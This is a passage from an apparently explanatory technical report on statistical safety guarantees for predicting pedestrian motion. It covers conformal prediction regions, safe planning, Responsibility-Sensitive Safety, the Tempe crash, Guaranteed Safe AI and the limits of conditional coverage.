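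If the scores vary continuously, this coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters K + 1 − m and m, where m is (K + 1)δ rounded down. For δ = 5%, the table gives the range of coverage across the middle 90% of possible calibration sets.

| Calibration trajectories | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 19 | 85.4% to 99.7% |
| 99 | 91.0% to 98.0% |
| 239 | 92.5% to 97.1% |
| 1,999 | 94.2% to 95.8% |

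Nineteen trajectories satisfy the theorem, but about one in seven engineers who used that many would get a region that covers fewer than 90% of people.

A larger radius can fix this. Lindemann and colleagues' survey gives a version in which coverage is at least 1 − δ for all but a fraction β of calibration sets. It raises the percentile used for C from 1 − δ to

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)).

With 2,000 trajectories and β = 1%, the engineer would use the 98.4th percentile of the errors instead of the 95th. This is a PAC guarantee, like TrajPAC's, but it applies to new people instead of shifted copies of one recorded track. Both versions still average over people, so coverage could be much lower for some kinds of people.

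### A controller that avoids the regions

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) used these regions to steer a robot around pedestrians. The robot uses model predictive control, meaning it plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first and then plans again.

At each step, a neural network forecasts each pedestrian's future positions. For each future time, the score is the largest prediction error among all pedestrians, so one radius C covers all of them at that time. The controller then looks for the path that minimizes its objective function while staying at least ε + C from every predicted position, where ε is the required safety distance.

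The safety argument uses the triangle inequality. If a pedestrian is at most C from her predicted position, and the robot is at least ε + C from that position, then the robot is at least ε from her. For example, if ε is 1 metre and C is 1.8 metres, the robot stays at least 2.8 metres from her predicted position. If she is 1.8 metres closer to the robot than predicted, they are still at least 1 metre apart.

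For a mission of T steps, each region gets a failure probability of δ/T. The robot carries out only the first step of each plan, so the proof needs only the one-step-ahead regions to be right. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most T × δ/T = δ. The robot therefore keeps its distance throughout the mission with probability at least 1 − δ.

The theorem assumes that the controller finds a path satisfying the constraints at every step, which may be impossible in a crowd. It also assumes that the robot's movements do not affect how people walk.

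In the first experiment, the robot moved among three simulated pedestrians for 20 steps, with δ = 5%. The experiment used 2,000 trajectories for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The regions drawn at the start contained the pedestrians throughout in 498 of the 500 tests, or 99.6%, so they were larger than a 95% guarantee required. Replanning at every step, instead of following the initial plan to the end, reduced the average cost of the robot's path from 414 to 367.1.

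The second experiment put a car and four pedestrians at an intersection in the driving simulator CARLA. The car broke the safety constraint in one of 100 runs. Lindemann and colleagues say that this confirms their theorem, but the controller they ran differed from the one in the proof in three ways:

- Each run had 60 steps, but they divided the failure budget by 30 because they had only 1,500 calibration trajectories. Sixty steps at 5%/30 each add up to 10%, not 5%.
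- For each distance ahead, they used the smallest radius they had found at any time in the run.
- They let the controller relax the safety constraint, so that it would always find a path.

The result is encouraging evidence for the method, but the theorem does not guarantee it. One violation in 100 runs is also statistically compatible with a true violation rate of about 5%. In both experiments, the test pedestrians followed pregenerated trajectories, so they could not react to the vehicle.

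### The cost of covering a whole trajectory

The forecast at the kerb has 12 steps. Suppose that an engineer wants a 95% chance that the pedestrian is inside the region at all of them. If the engineer splits the failure budget equally, each step gets 5%/12, or about 0.42%. The data requirement is then

K ≥ (1 − 1/240)/(1/240) = 239.

With exactly 239 calibration trajectories, the radius at each step is the largest of 239 errors, so one strange trajectory could determine all 12 radii.

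Splitting the budget is also wasteful when errors at different steps occur together, as they usually do. If misses at the 12 steps were independent, the total failure probability would be 4.9%, close to the permitted 5%. But someone who crosses after the forecaster predicted waiting is away from the predicted position at nearly every step. If the same people caused the misses at all 12 steps, the total would be 0.42%, and the regions would be much larger than necessary. This probably explains part of the 99.6% coverage in the first experiment.

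The alternative is to score the whole trajectory once, for example by its largest error at any step. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses the largest error over all time steps and all agents. Each calibration trajectory then gives one score, and 19 trajectories are enough for a 95% guarantee over all 12 steps.

Using the largest error across all steps as the score makes the regions for early steps larger than necessary, because forecasts get worse with time. If typical errors grow from 0.1 metres at the first step to 1.2 metres at the twelfth, the largest error nearly always comes from the last few steps. The region then has the same radius, perhaps 2.4 metres, at every step, and a car passing the pedestrian now would have to allow for an error that only occurs several seconds ahead. An engineer can avoid this by dividing each error by the typical error for its step, estimated from separate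 data, before taking the largest. If the calibrated value of this scaled score is 2, the radius grows from 0.2 metres at the first step to 2.4 metres at the last.

A guarantee at 12 separate moments leaves gaps of 0.4 seconds, in which the pedestrian can walk about half a metre. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) covers such gaps by using a known limit on how fast the position can change. Suppose the region's radius is 0.5 metres at two consecutive steps and the pedestrian moves no faster than 3 m/s. Halfway between the steps, she can be at most 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1 metres from either predicted position, so the region is the overlap of two discs of radius 1.1 metres centred on those positions.

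### Two modes and the shape of the region

A single disc is a poor prediction region for pedestrians who might wait at the kerb or cross. Suppose that after 4.8 seconds the 70% who wait are within half a metre of the kerb, and the 30% who cross are within half a metre of a point 5.76 metres away. If the forecaster predicts waiting, its error for everyone who crosses exceeds 5.26 metres, so a 95% disc needs a radius larger than that. Its area is at least 87 square metres, and most of it covers places where nobody goes. A 70% disc needs a radius of only half a metre, so it is valid even though it never contains anyone who crosses.

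A different score gives a better-shaped region. If the forecaster outputs both modes and the score is the distance to the nearer one, the region consists of two discs, each with a radius of at most half a metre, so their total area is at most about 1.6 square metres.

*Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025), which is about medical images, describes a version of conformal prediction for forecasters that produce samples. The prediction region is the union of balls centred on the samples, with a radius calibrated on held-out data. The nonconformity score is the distance from the truth to the nearest sample, which is a best-of-k error. Best-of-20 error works well as a nonconformity score, even though it is a misleading benchmark, because calibration compensates for its leniency.

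The size of the resulting region also reflects how accurate the forecaster is. If the forecaster gives crossing a 10% probability, 20 samples contain no crossing 12% of the time. Since 30% of people cross, the samples miss a crossing in 3.6% of cases, and small balls still achieve 95% coverage. If the forecaster gives crossing only a 5% probability, the samples miss a crossing in 10.8% of cases, and the balls have to grow to more than 5 metres to reach the same coverage.

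Zhang and Alanwar compared region shapes on real recordings. Their output layer produces several modes, and their score uses the nearest one, so the region is a union of boxes. They aimed for 90% coverage of whole 12-step trajectories, which have 24 coordinates. For each region, the table gives the side of a 24-dimensional cube with the same volume.

| Recordings | Single box | Boxes from a Gaussian mixture | Zhang and Alanwar's boxes |
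|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, average of five scenes | 4.4 m | 3.8 m | 2.6 m |
| Pedestrians, HOTEL scene only | 4.4 m | 3.0 m | 4.3 m |
| Vehicles, Argoverse 2 | 38 m | 30 m | 7.9 m |

Averaged over the pedestrian recordings, their regions have about 300,000 times less volume than a single box, but this comes from sides only 1.7 times shorter. The difference on the vehicle recordings is much larger. The Gaussian mixture's better result on HOTEL is partly misleading, because its region contained only 84.6% of the trajectories, while their regions contained 93%.

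A prediction region doesn't give the probabilities of the outcomes inside it, whatever its shape. A forecaster that correctly gives crossing a 30% chance and one that wrongly gives it 60% both lead to the same two small discs. The car with the loss function described earlier should slow down if the chance of crossing is above 20%, but the region doesn't show whether it is. If only 4% of people crossed, a valid 95% region could leave crossing out.

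### Calibrating a formula instead of a position

Conformal prediction can also apply directly to a logical requirement. Lindemann and colleagues' survey covers requirements in signal temporal logic, the language that Sohani and colleagues used for traffic norms. Each formula has a margin, which is positive if a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it. For "the car stays more than 2 metres from her for the next 12 steps", the margin is the smallest distance over those steps minus 2 metres.

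Suppose the forecast implies a margin of 1.5 metres. The engineer measures how far the predicted margin exceeded the actual one in each calibration run. If the conformal bound on this difference is 1.1 metres, the actual margin is at least 0.4 metres with 95% probability, and a monitor in the car can report that the requirement will hold. If the predicted margin had been 0.8 metres, the result would have been inconclusive. Each run gives one score, so 19 runs are enough however many steps the formula covers.

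The 95% is an average over all runs, including inconclusive ones. Suppose the monitor reports safety in 20 of 100 runs and the bound fails in five. If all five failures are among those 20, up to a quarter of the safety reports could be wrong.

Engineers can also use the method before deployment. If they record the margin in 19 complete test runs, the margin in the next run has at least a 95% chance of being no smaller than the smallest of the 19. This needs no forecaster, but the next run has to be exchangeable with the tests.

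### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Newer planners deal with larger crowds and situations in which no path satisfies all the constraints. In *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, Yang, Lee and Han (2025) simulated a robot among 40 moving obstacles that did not react to it. Splitting the budget to cover every obstacle at every step would take 23,999 calibration trajectories for 40 obstacles, a forecast of 30 steps and δ = 5%.

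Computing time is limited too, so their planner uses an accurate but slow forecaster for the most dangerous obstacles and a fast one for the others. If time runs out, the planner ignores the least dangerous obstacles. The table gives the share of 500 runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision, followed by the average number of steps in successful runs.

| Time for forecasting | Both forecasters | Accurate one only | Fast one only |
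|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 93.0% (167 steps) | 71.0% (120) | 93.8% (193) |
| 45 ms | 96.0% (174) | 94.2% (164) | 94.4% (193) |
| 60 ms | 97.0% (175) | 97.4% (170) | 95.8% (195) |

The 71% reflects a limit of the guarantee, which applies only to obstacles that the planner considers. With 30 milliseconds, the accurate forecaster left too many out. The 120-step figure is low mostly because the robot tended to succeed only in the easier runs. The fast forecaster's less accurate predictions needed larger regions and led to longer routes. Yang and colleagues prove that enlarging the regions can never make an earlier arrival possible. Their safety theorem covers one 30-step forecast, but successful runs usually took more than 160 steps.

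*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that searches for a route on a grid, trading travel time against confidence at each point. The paper proves that the probability of failure over the whole route is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at each point. With 95% confidence at each point, this bound is 60% after 12 points and reaches 100% after 20, so long routes need much higher confidence at each one. The paper shows example runs but gives no success rates.

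*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the theorem and uses the regions to train a robot by reinforcement learning. The robot receives an adaptive version of the regions as input, and training penalises it for entering them. In simulation, it reached its goal in 96.9% of runs and collided in 2.9%, compared with 92.7% and 7.3% for a robot trained without the regions. The robot trained without them took about a quarter less time, however.

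*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a safe path always exists. Treating the regions as strict constraints can leave the controller with no solution, so the controller first plans a path using only a penalty for getting too close. It then checks whether that path avoids the regions. If not, it checks a list of alternatives, such as slowing down or turning, and finally braking. If braking also fails the check, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

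The theorem by Guo and colleagues bounds the fraction of steps on which the robot gets too close to someone. The bound is the sum of δ, the fraction of steps with no certified action, the fraction on which the robot lost track of a pedestrian, and a term that shrinks slowly as the run gets longer. If the robot has no certified action on 10% of steps and δ is 5%, the bound is at least 15%. This guarantee is weaker than the 2023 theorem's but more useful in a crowd, because it still gives a bound when the controller cannot find a safe path. Guo and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a four-legged robot, and report a good balance between safety and efficiency compared with other methods.

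### Covering the person and bounding the output

Smoothing certificates also produce regions around a forecast, but those regions bound the model's output and need not contain the person. For example, smoothing certified one forecast to stay exactly at the kerb, but 30% of its errors were nearly 6 metres. Conformal calibration would reveal those errors, and a 95% region would have to include them.

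Smoothing has the advantage over conformal prediction that its certificate holds for every shift up to its radius, whatever the cause. Bahari and colleagues point out that conformal prediction depends on the noise in the calibration set. Its coverage guarantee no longer applies if the engineer calibrates with a good tracker and the car has a worse one, or if an attacker alters the track.

An engineer can combine the two guarantees. Suppose she calibrates a smoothed forecaster on ordinary tracks and gets a radius of 1.8 metres. In the car, the smoothing certificate shows that no permitted shift of the track could have moved the forecast by more than 0.4 metres. By the triangle inequality, a disc of radius 2.2 metres around the forecast contains the pedestrian with 95% probability, even if an attacker chose the shift. This works only if the attack alters what the car's sensors record and not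 how the pedestrian moves.

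## Specifying the whole system instead of the predictor

A car that drives slowly enough can keep a safe distance from a pedestrian even if its forecaster is poor. Some researchers therefore want to specify the car's behaviour without exactly specifying the forecaster. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues argue that formally specifying some learned components may be impossible, and may also be unnecessary. Nobody has a formula for telling people apart from other objects, but an engineer can easily specify that a moving car must keep a minimum distance from everything around it.

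A distance rule also avoids the problem of the unknown response distribution, because a single recording can show that the car broke it. For example, a recording of the moving car half a metre from a pedestrian shows that it broke a rule to stay at least 1 metre away. The rule is also closer to what people care about. A forecasting error does no harm if the car is already stopping for a red light, but a predictor with a good average score can still make an error that causes the car to hit someone.

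Seshia and colleagues would still like a specification for testing the learned component, but would accept an approximate one inferred from examples of its behaviour. If the car broke the distance rule, engineers could then ask whether a different forecast would have prevented the violation.

### Forecast error and driving performance

This argument matters more because the forecasters with the lowest errors often don't produce the best driving. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) connected a range of forecasters to planners in a driving simulator and scored the driving for safety, comfort and efficiency. A forecaster's displacement error on recorded data predicted these scores poorly. This was partly because slow forecasters left the planner less time, and partly because the car's driving changed how others moved, which led to situations that weren't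 in the recordings. Error measured during the simulated drives predicted the scores much better.

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi and colleagues, 2025) also found that lower error on recordings did not always lead to better driving. Driving also depended on whether forecasts stayed consistent from one moment to the next and whether the forecaster suited the planner. In some cases, driving was as good or better when a forecaster was replaced with a version that had up to 86% fewer parameters. Yang and colleagues' robot did better with a fast forecaster than with a more accurate one when computing time was short.

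Planners can also make rare errors matter more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a planner may favour actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a car compares ten routes past a crowd. The forecaster correctly gives nine of them a 2% risk of a near miss, but gives the tenth 0% when the true risk is 12%. The forecaster's average error is only 1.2 percentage points, but the planner will choose the tenth route every time.

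These results are stronger evidence against using displacement error than against specifying forecasters at all. A forecaster that gave the right probabilities, including in situations created by the car's own driving, would suit any planner that used them properly.

### Assumptions that the car can monitor

The distance rule is easy to write, but nobody can prove that a car will obey it without assuming something about how people behave. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a highway. If the other cars drive into it, it cannot avoid a collision, and the only way to rule this out is to leave the car parked.

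Seshia and colleagues propose making the assumptions explicit. While designing the car, engineers look for a set of assumptions A about its environment such that

if A holds, then Φ holds,

where Φ is the distance rule. The car then checks A continuously while it drives. The check has to be fast, and if there is a human operator, the car should be able to explain A to them. Ideally, A would assume as little as possible, but engineers may have to accept a stronger assumption that is easier to check. By 2017, researchers had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

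At the kerb, one assumption might be that nobody steps into the road less than 10 metres in front of the car. The car can detect a violation only when somebody steps out. At 10 m/s, with half a second to respond and braking at 8 m/s², it needs 11.25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car will still be moving at about 4.5 m/s when it reaches her. Monitoring an assumption therefore protects people only if the car can still keep its distance after the assumption has failed. The engineer could instead assume that nobody near the kerb is walking towards the road. That assumption would fail earlier and give the car more time, but it would be false much more often.

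Other assumptions concern things no sensor can measure directly. For instance, Lindemann and colleagues' safety theorem for conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which a car cannot check from one encounter. Seshia and colleagues suggest the car might track estimates of other drivers' intentions and driving styles. Those estimates would probably come from a learned model, so the car would need a good predictor of people to check its assumptions about them.

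### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash shows what can happen when an assumption about pedestrians is wrong. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not predict that she would cross, because she was not at a crosswalk. The software also kept changing its label for her, which left it unable to predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and even then it suppressed hard braking and steering. Rappler quotes the NTSB as finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

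The distance rule is correct here, since the car plainly broke it. The mistake was in the assumptions. Most people do cross at crosswalks, so a forecaster that predicts everyone will do so may have a low average error. This woman's movement contradicted that prediction for several seconds, and a monitor that compared forecasts with her actual movement might have caught the failure in time. However, a monitor only checks assumptions that somebody has written down, and engineers can easily miss one they don't know they are making.

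Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Besides the problem with the forecaster, the safety driver was watching a video, and Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car less than five months before the crash.

### A safe distance between two cars

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye wrote the assumptions into the rule itself. Under their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car must never cause a collision and must be careful enough to allow for other people's reasonable mistakes, but it doesn't have to avoid every collision. They present this as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care.

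The simplest case is one car following another. The rear car assumes that the car ahead will brake at no more than a certain rate, a_ahead. It allows for a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate a_accel, and after that it brakes at a rate of at least a_brake. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_brake) − v_f² / (2 a_ahead),

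or zero if this is negative. The first three terms add up to the distance that the rear car needs to stop. The last is the distance that the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the rear car has a response time of 1 second, during which it accelerates at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres to stop. The gap it must keep depends on the hardest braking assumed for the car ahead.

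| Hardest braking assumed ahead | Front car's stopping distance | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 48.2 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | 56.5 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20.0 m | 61.5 m |
| No limit | 0 m | 81.5 m |

Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has to start braking within its response time. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction. Each dangerous period begins from a safe gap, the formula guarantees no collision during it, and it ends with either a safe gap or the rear car at a standstill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also formally verified RSS, both for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching head-on, where both have to brake.

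The formula doesn't use a forecast, so a bad forecaster cannot invalidate the proof. But the proof assumes a limit on how hard the driver ahead will brake. If the rear car keeps a gap of 48.2 metres, based on a limit of 6 m/s², but the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car could hit the stopped car at about 8 m/s. The theorem would still be true, because the driver ahead exceeded the assumed limit. Assuming a higher limit makes such crashes rarer, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that with no limit, the car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

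RSS does use a very crude prediction of human behaviour when somebody else breaks the rules. The car must then take evasive action if it can do so without causing another accident. To check whether a manoeuvre will work, the car assumes that the other driver will keep accelerating or braking at the current rate, and that a braking car will stay stopped once it stops.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer proof partly because testing would take so long. They want self-driving cars to cause at most one death per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers, and they estimate that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again. A proof avoids this, but someone still has to measure how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s². That is much easier because it can be done from recordings of ordinary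 traffic, without the self-driving car on the road.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits. So far, an industry group has done much of the work on which assumptions to make. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the minimum assumptions developers must consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in a set of driving scenarios. It leaves the numerical limits open. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* announces an amendment, IEEE 2846a, which adds scenarios and types of road user. The approved draft was already on sale, and formal publication was due that summer. All eight voting members of the working group are companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox, and regulators occasionally attend as observers.

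In June 2026, a UN forum adopted a regulation that requires automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The framework consists of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, gives the full standard as a "competent and careful" driver. Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027, because a notice dated 30 July gave governments six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object.

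Applying this standard requires working out what a competent and careful driver would do, so the specification itself needs a model of human behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal that manufacturers should explain how they apply the phrase. They could use a reference driver model or a behaviour-based approach.

An older rule, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, contains two reference driver models, which help to decide whether a human could have prevented a given crash. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both on 38 near-crashes in which another car abruptly cut in front of an American driver. The study removed the driver's braking from each recording and let the models react instead.

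The first model detects a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. In the 34 cases where it reacted, it typically braked half a second later than the human had, and it crashed three times. The second model typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human and never crashed, but it once braked for a car two lanes away.

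The comparison slightly favours the humans, because drivers in near-crashes by definition avoided a collision. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events in the original set were crashes. Olleja and colleagues also think the drivers were no more careful than average, and two-thirds of them were under 35. If so, a self-driving car could match the first model and still be worse than ordinary drivers at handling sudden cut-ins. With the second model, regulators could blame a car for a crash that no human would have prevented.

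### Planning for everything a person could do

Engineers can avoid deciding what behaviour is reasonable by planning for everything a person is physically able to do. A person's reachable set contains every position they could occupy at a given time, within limits such as a maximum speed. If the pedestrian at the kerb can move at up to 3 m/s in any direction, her reachable set after 4.8 seconds is a disc with a radius of 14.4 metres and an area of about 650 square metres. That is more than 400 times the area of the two small discs in the conformal example, though those discs allowed for only 95% of people.

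Critics usually object that worst-case sets stop the robot from moving. Suppose a car has to pass 1 metre from a pedestrian who might run towards it at 3 m/s at any moment. She could reach the car's path in a third of a second. Braking at 8 m/s² with no delay, the car could stop in that time only if it was travelling at less than 2.7 m/s, or about 10 km/h. With a response time of half a second, it could not stop in time at any speed, so it could never drive past her.

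*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) looks for a middle course. The robot predicts people with a model of their goals, but it keeps checking how well the model fits. The probability that a person takes action u is proportional to

exp(β × Q(u)),

where Q(u) measures how well the action serves the person's presumed goal and β represents the robot's confidence in the model. When β is high, the model predicts that people will nearly always take the best action. When β is zero, every action is equally likely. The robot updates its beliefs about β with Bayes' rule each time the person moves.

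For example, suppose a person can step left or right, and stepping right has a Q value 1 higher. The robot initially assigns equal probability to β being 2 or 0. She steps right 88% of the time if β is 2 and 50% of the time if β is 0, so the robot's overall prediction that she will step right is 69%. If she steps left, the probability that β is 2 drops from 50% to 19%, and the predicted chance that her next step is to the right falls to 57%. After a second step to the left, it is 52%. The planner keeps the estimated probability of a collision below a threshold, so the robot gives her more room as its predictions become less certain. Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small drone flying near a walking person.

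This is a monitored assumption that can fail gradually, but low confidence is not the same as planning for the worst case. If β is zero, the model treats each step as an independent coin toss, so it assigns a probability of 1 in 4,096 to a person walking steadily left for 12 steps. Yet people who don't have the goal the robot expects usually walk straight towards another one.

*A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) uses the model only to rule out very unlikely actions. The robot then plans for every possible sequence of the remaining actions, including twelve steps to the left. The resulting set is smaller than the full reachable set, so the robot can move more freely. The guarantee fails if someone takes an action that the model ruled out.

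### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the system-level approach to AI in general. It proposes a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. These roughly match the environment model E, the property Φ and the verifier in the 2017 scheme, and Seshia is an author of both papers. If the verifier can show that the AI's outputs are safe, nobody needs to understand how the AI works internally.

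In many applications, the world model would have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, because such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They propose giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. This has the same drawback as a reachable set, and it can produce the spurious bug reports that Seshia and colleagues expected from over-broad models.

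Critics doubt that any world model will be good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs about AI in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), Delgrange supports the general aim but says that many current methods need an accurate model of the environment or do not scale to large problems. He writes that "such assumptions collapse" in open-ended settings.

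One reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this guarantee falls from 90% for 100 steps to 37% for 1,000, and someone still has to estimate ε for human behaviour.

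Another, less convincing reply is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a model inside an AI may be impossible for people to audit. The AI also needs to predict only the people its plan depends on, whereas a safety proof has to cover everyone the AI might harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, a car's record of a million safe miles may no longer predict its safety if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. They also point out that one system can combine models of different quality. A verifier could use a very accurate model of the brakes and a much looser one of pedestrians, and prove that the car stops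 in time for anyone who moves no faster than 3 m/s.

Delgrange proposes that the system continually measure how well its world model matches reality. In his example, a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the route is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. This is a research agenda, not yet a working system. Detecting that a robot has little data about a corridor should also be much easier than detecting that the people in a familiar one are about to change their habits.

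## Whether a guarantee must hold for each person or only on average

A prediction region that contains 95% of pedestrians can miss every child who runs into the road. Researchers accept this but disagree about how much it counts against a guarantee that holds only on average.

Lindemann and colleagues recommend conformal prediction because it scales to complex systems and assumes nothing about the learned model or the distribution of the data. Its basic guarantee is marginal coverage, which is averaged over all cases. In its defense, stronger guarantees are largely unavailable under the same conditions. *SPARC* (2026), which presents a forecaster of human motion, describes its guarantee as marginal and says that strong conditional guarantees without further assumptions remain an open problem.

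Critics want conditional coverage, a guarantee that holds within each kind of case. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but wrong for everyone under 25. A 22-year-old patient gains nothing from accurate predictions for older people.

### The arithmetic of a small group

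Suppose that 2% of pedestrians are running children and the regions contain none of them. If c is the coverage of everyone else, then

0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × c = 0.95,

so c is 96.9%. Covering an extra 1.9% of the other pedestrians is enough to make up for a complete failure on the children.

Split conformal calibration would not reveal the problem. Among 2,000 calibration recordings, about 40 would show running children. The radius is the 1,901st smallest error, so the sizes of the 99 largest errors don't affect it. If the children's errors are all among those 99, the radius is the same whether the children ended up 3 or 12 metres from their predicted positions.

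*CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports a similar result with real data. It used 4.04 million Texas crash records to predict injury severity on a five-level scale. Injury severity is not behaviour, but the same statistics apply. With one threshold for everybody, all seven models reached 90% coverage overall, but each covered at most 86.8% of either motorcyclists or drivers without seat belts. One model covered only 37.4% of the unbelted drivers. Calibrating separately in four groups brought every model to between 89.8% and 90.7% in every group. For the high-risk groups, however, the prediction sets then spanned 3.6 to 4.6 of the five levels on average. The overall coverage figure had hidden how little the models could predict about the severity of these people's injuries.

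### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

The ideal guarantee would be

Pr(the person is inside the region | input = x) ≥ 95%, for every distribution of the data and almost every input x.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that no useful method can satisfy a guarantee for each exact input when exact inputs never recur. In Vovk's version, a method with a 95% guarantee must produce an infinitely large region at least 95% of the time for almost every such input.

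The proof compares two worlds that the data cannot tell apart. For pedestrians, it goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a set of tracks so narrow that only one pedestrian in a million has a track in it. A calibration set of 2,000 people then has only a 0.2% chance of including one.
2. Imagine a second world in which people with those tracks could end up anywhere within 1,000 kilometres, while everyone else behaves as before.
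3. The calibration data will almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method draws the same region for a person with one of those tracks. A region of ordinary size would nearly always miss her in the second world.
4. The guarantee has to hold in the second world too, so the region must be enormous in both.

Even with a limit on pedestrians' speed, a distribution-free guarantee for every input is hardly better than planning for everything a person could physically do. Vovk also proves that when there are finitely many outcomes, each must be in the prediction set at least 95% of the time. The same argument works for positions. A pedestrian moving at up to 3 m/s could reach roughly 650 square metres in 4.8 seconds, and the predicted region must cover at least 620 of them on average.

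The theorem rules out only the full combination of demands. Coverage for each input is possible if inputs recur, as they do when a survey simulator receives only a respondent's age group and level of education. It is also possible if the engineer assumes a particular form for the distribution, such as a linear model with Gaussian errors. Lei and Wasserman show that, with enough data, a predictor can approach coverage for each input if the distribution is smooth, meaning that similar inputs lead to similar behaviour. That assumption is questionable at a kerb, where a slight lean can mean that someone is about to step out.

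One compromise is to require 95% coverage only in groups that make up at least 2% of pedestrians. A crude way to achieve this is to use regions that miss at most 0.1% of all pedestrians, since they can then miss at most 0.1/2, or 5%, of any such group. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method does better, so the engineer has to use 99.9% regions for everybody. The requirement is hard to meet because it covers every group of that size, including absurd ones. Each track is practically unique, so any collection of people can be defined by its tracks, including exactly those whom the regions missed.

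### Naming the groups in advance

The result changes if the engineer lists the groups beforehand. She can then sort the calibration recordings by group and compute a separate radius for each, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. The same proof applies within each group.

The minimum of 19 recordings for a 95% region now applies to each group, and Vovk suggests keeping a typical group above about 100 recordings. The table shows how many recordings of the general public would contain that many members of the group on average.

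| Group's share of pedestrians | Recordings for 19 members | Recordings for 100 members | Overall coverage that would protect the group without naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 2,000 | 99.75% |
| 2% | 950 | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 3,800 | 20,000 | 99.975% |
| 0.1% | 19,000 | 100,000 | 99.995% |

Protecting a 2% group without naming it takes at least 999 recordings, about as many as the 950 needed to find 19 members. But if the engineer names the group, only its members get the larger regions. Calibration within a group doesn't depend on how common the group is, so she could also make fewer recordings by looking for running children outside schools, provided that they run like children elsewhere.

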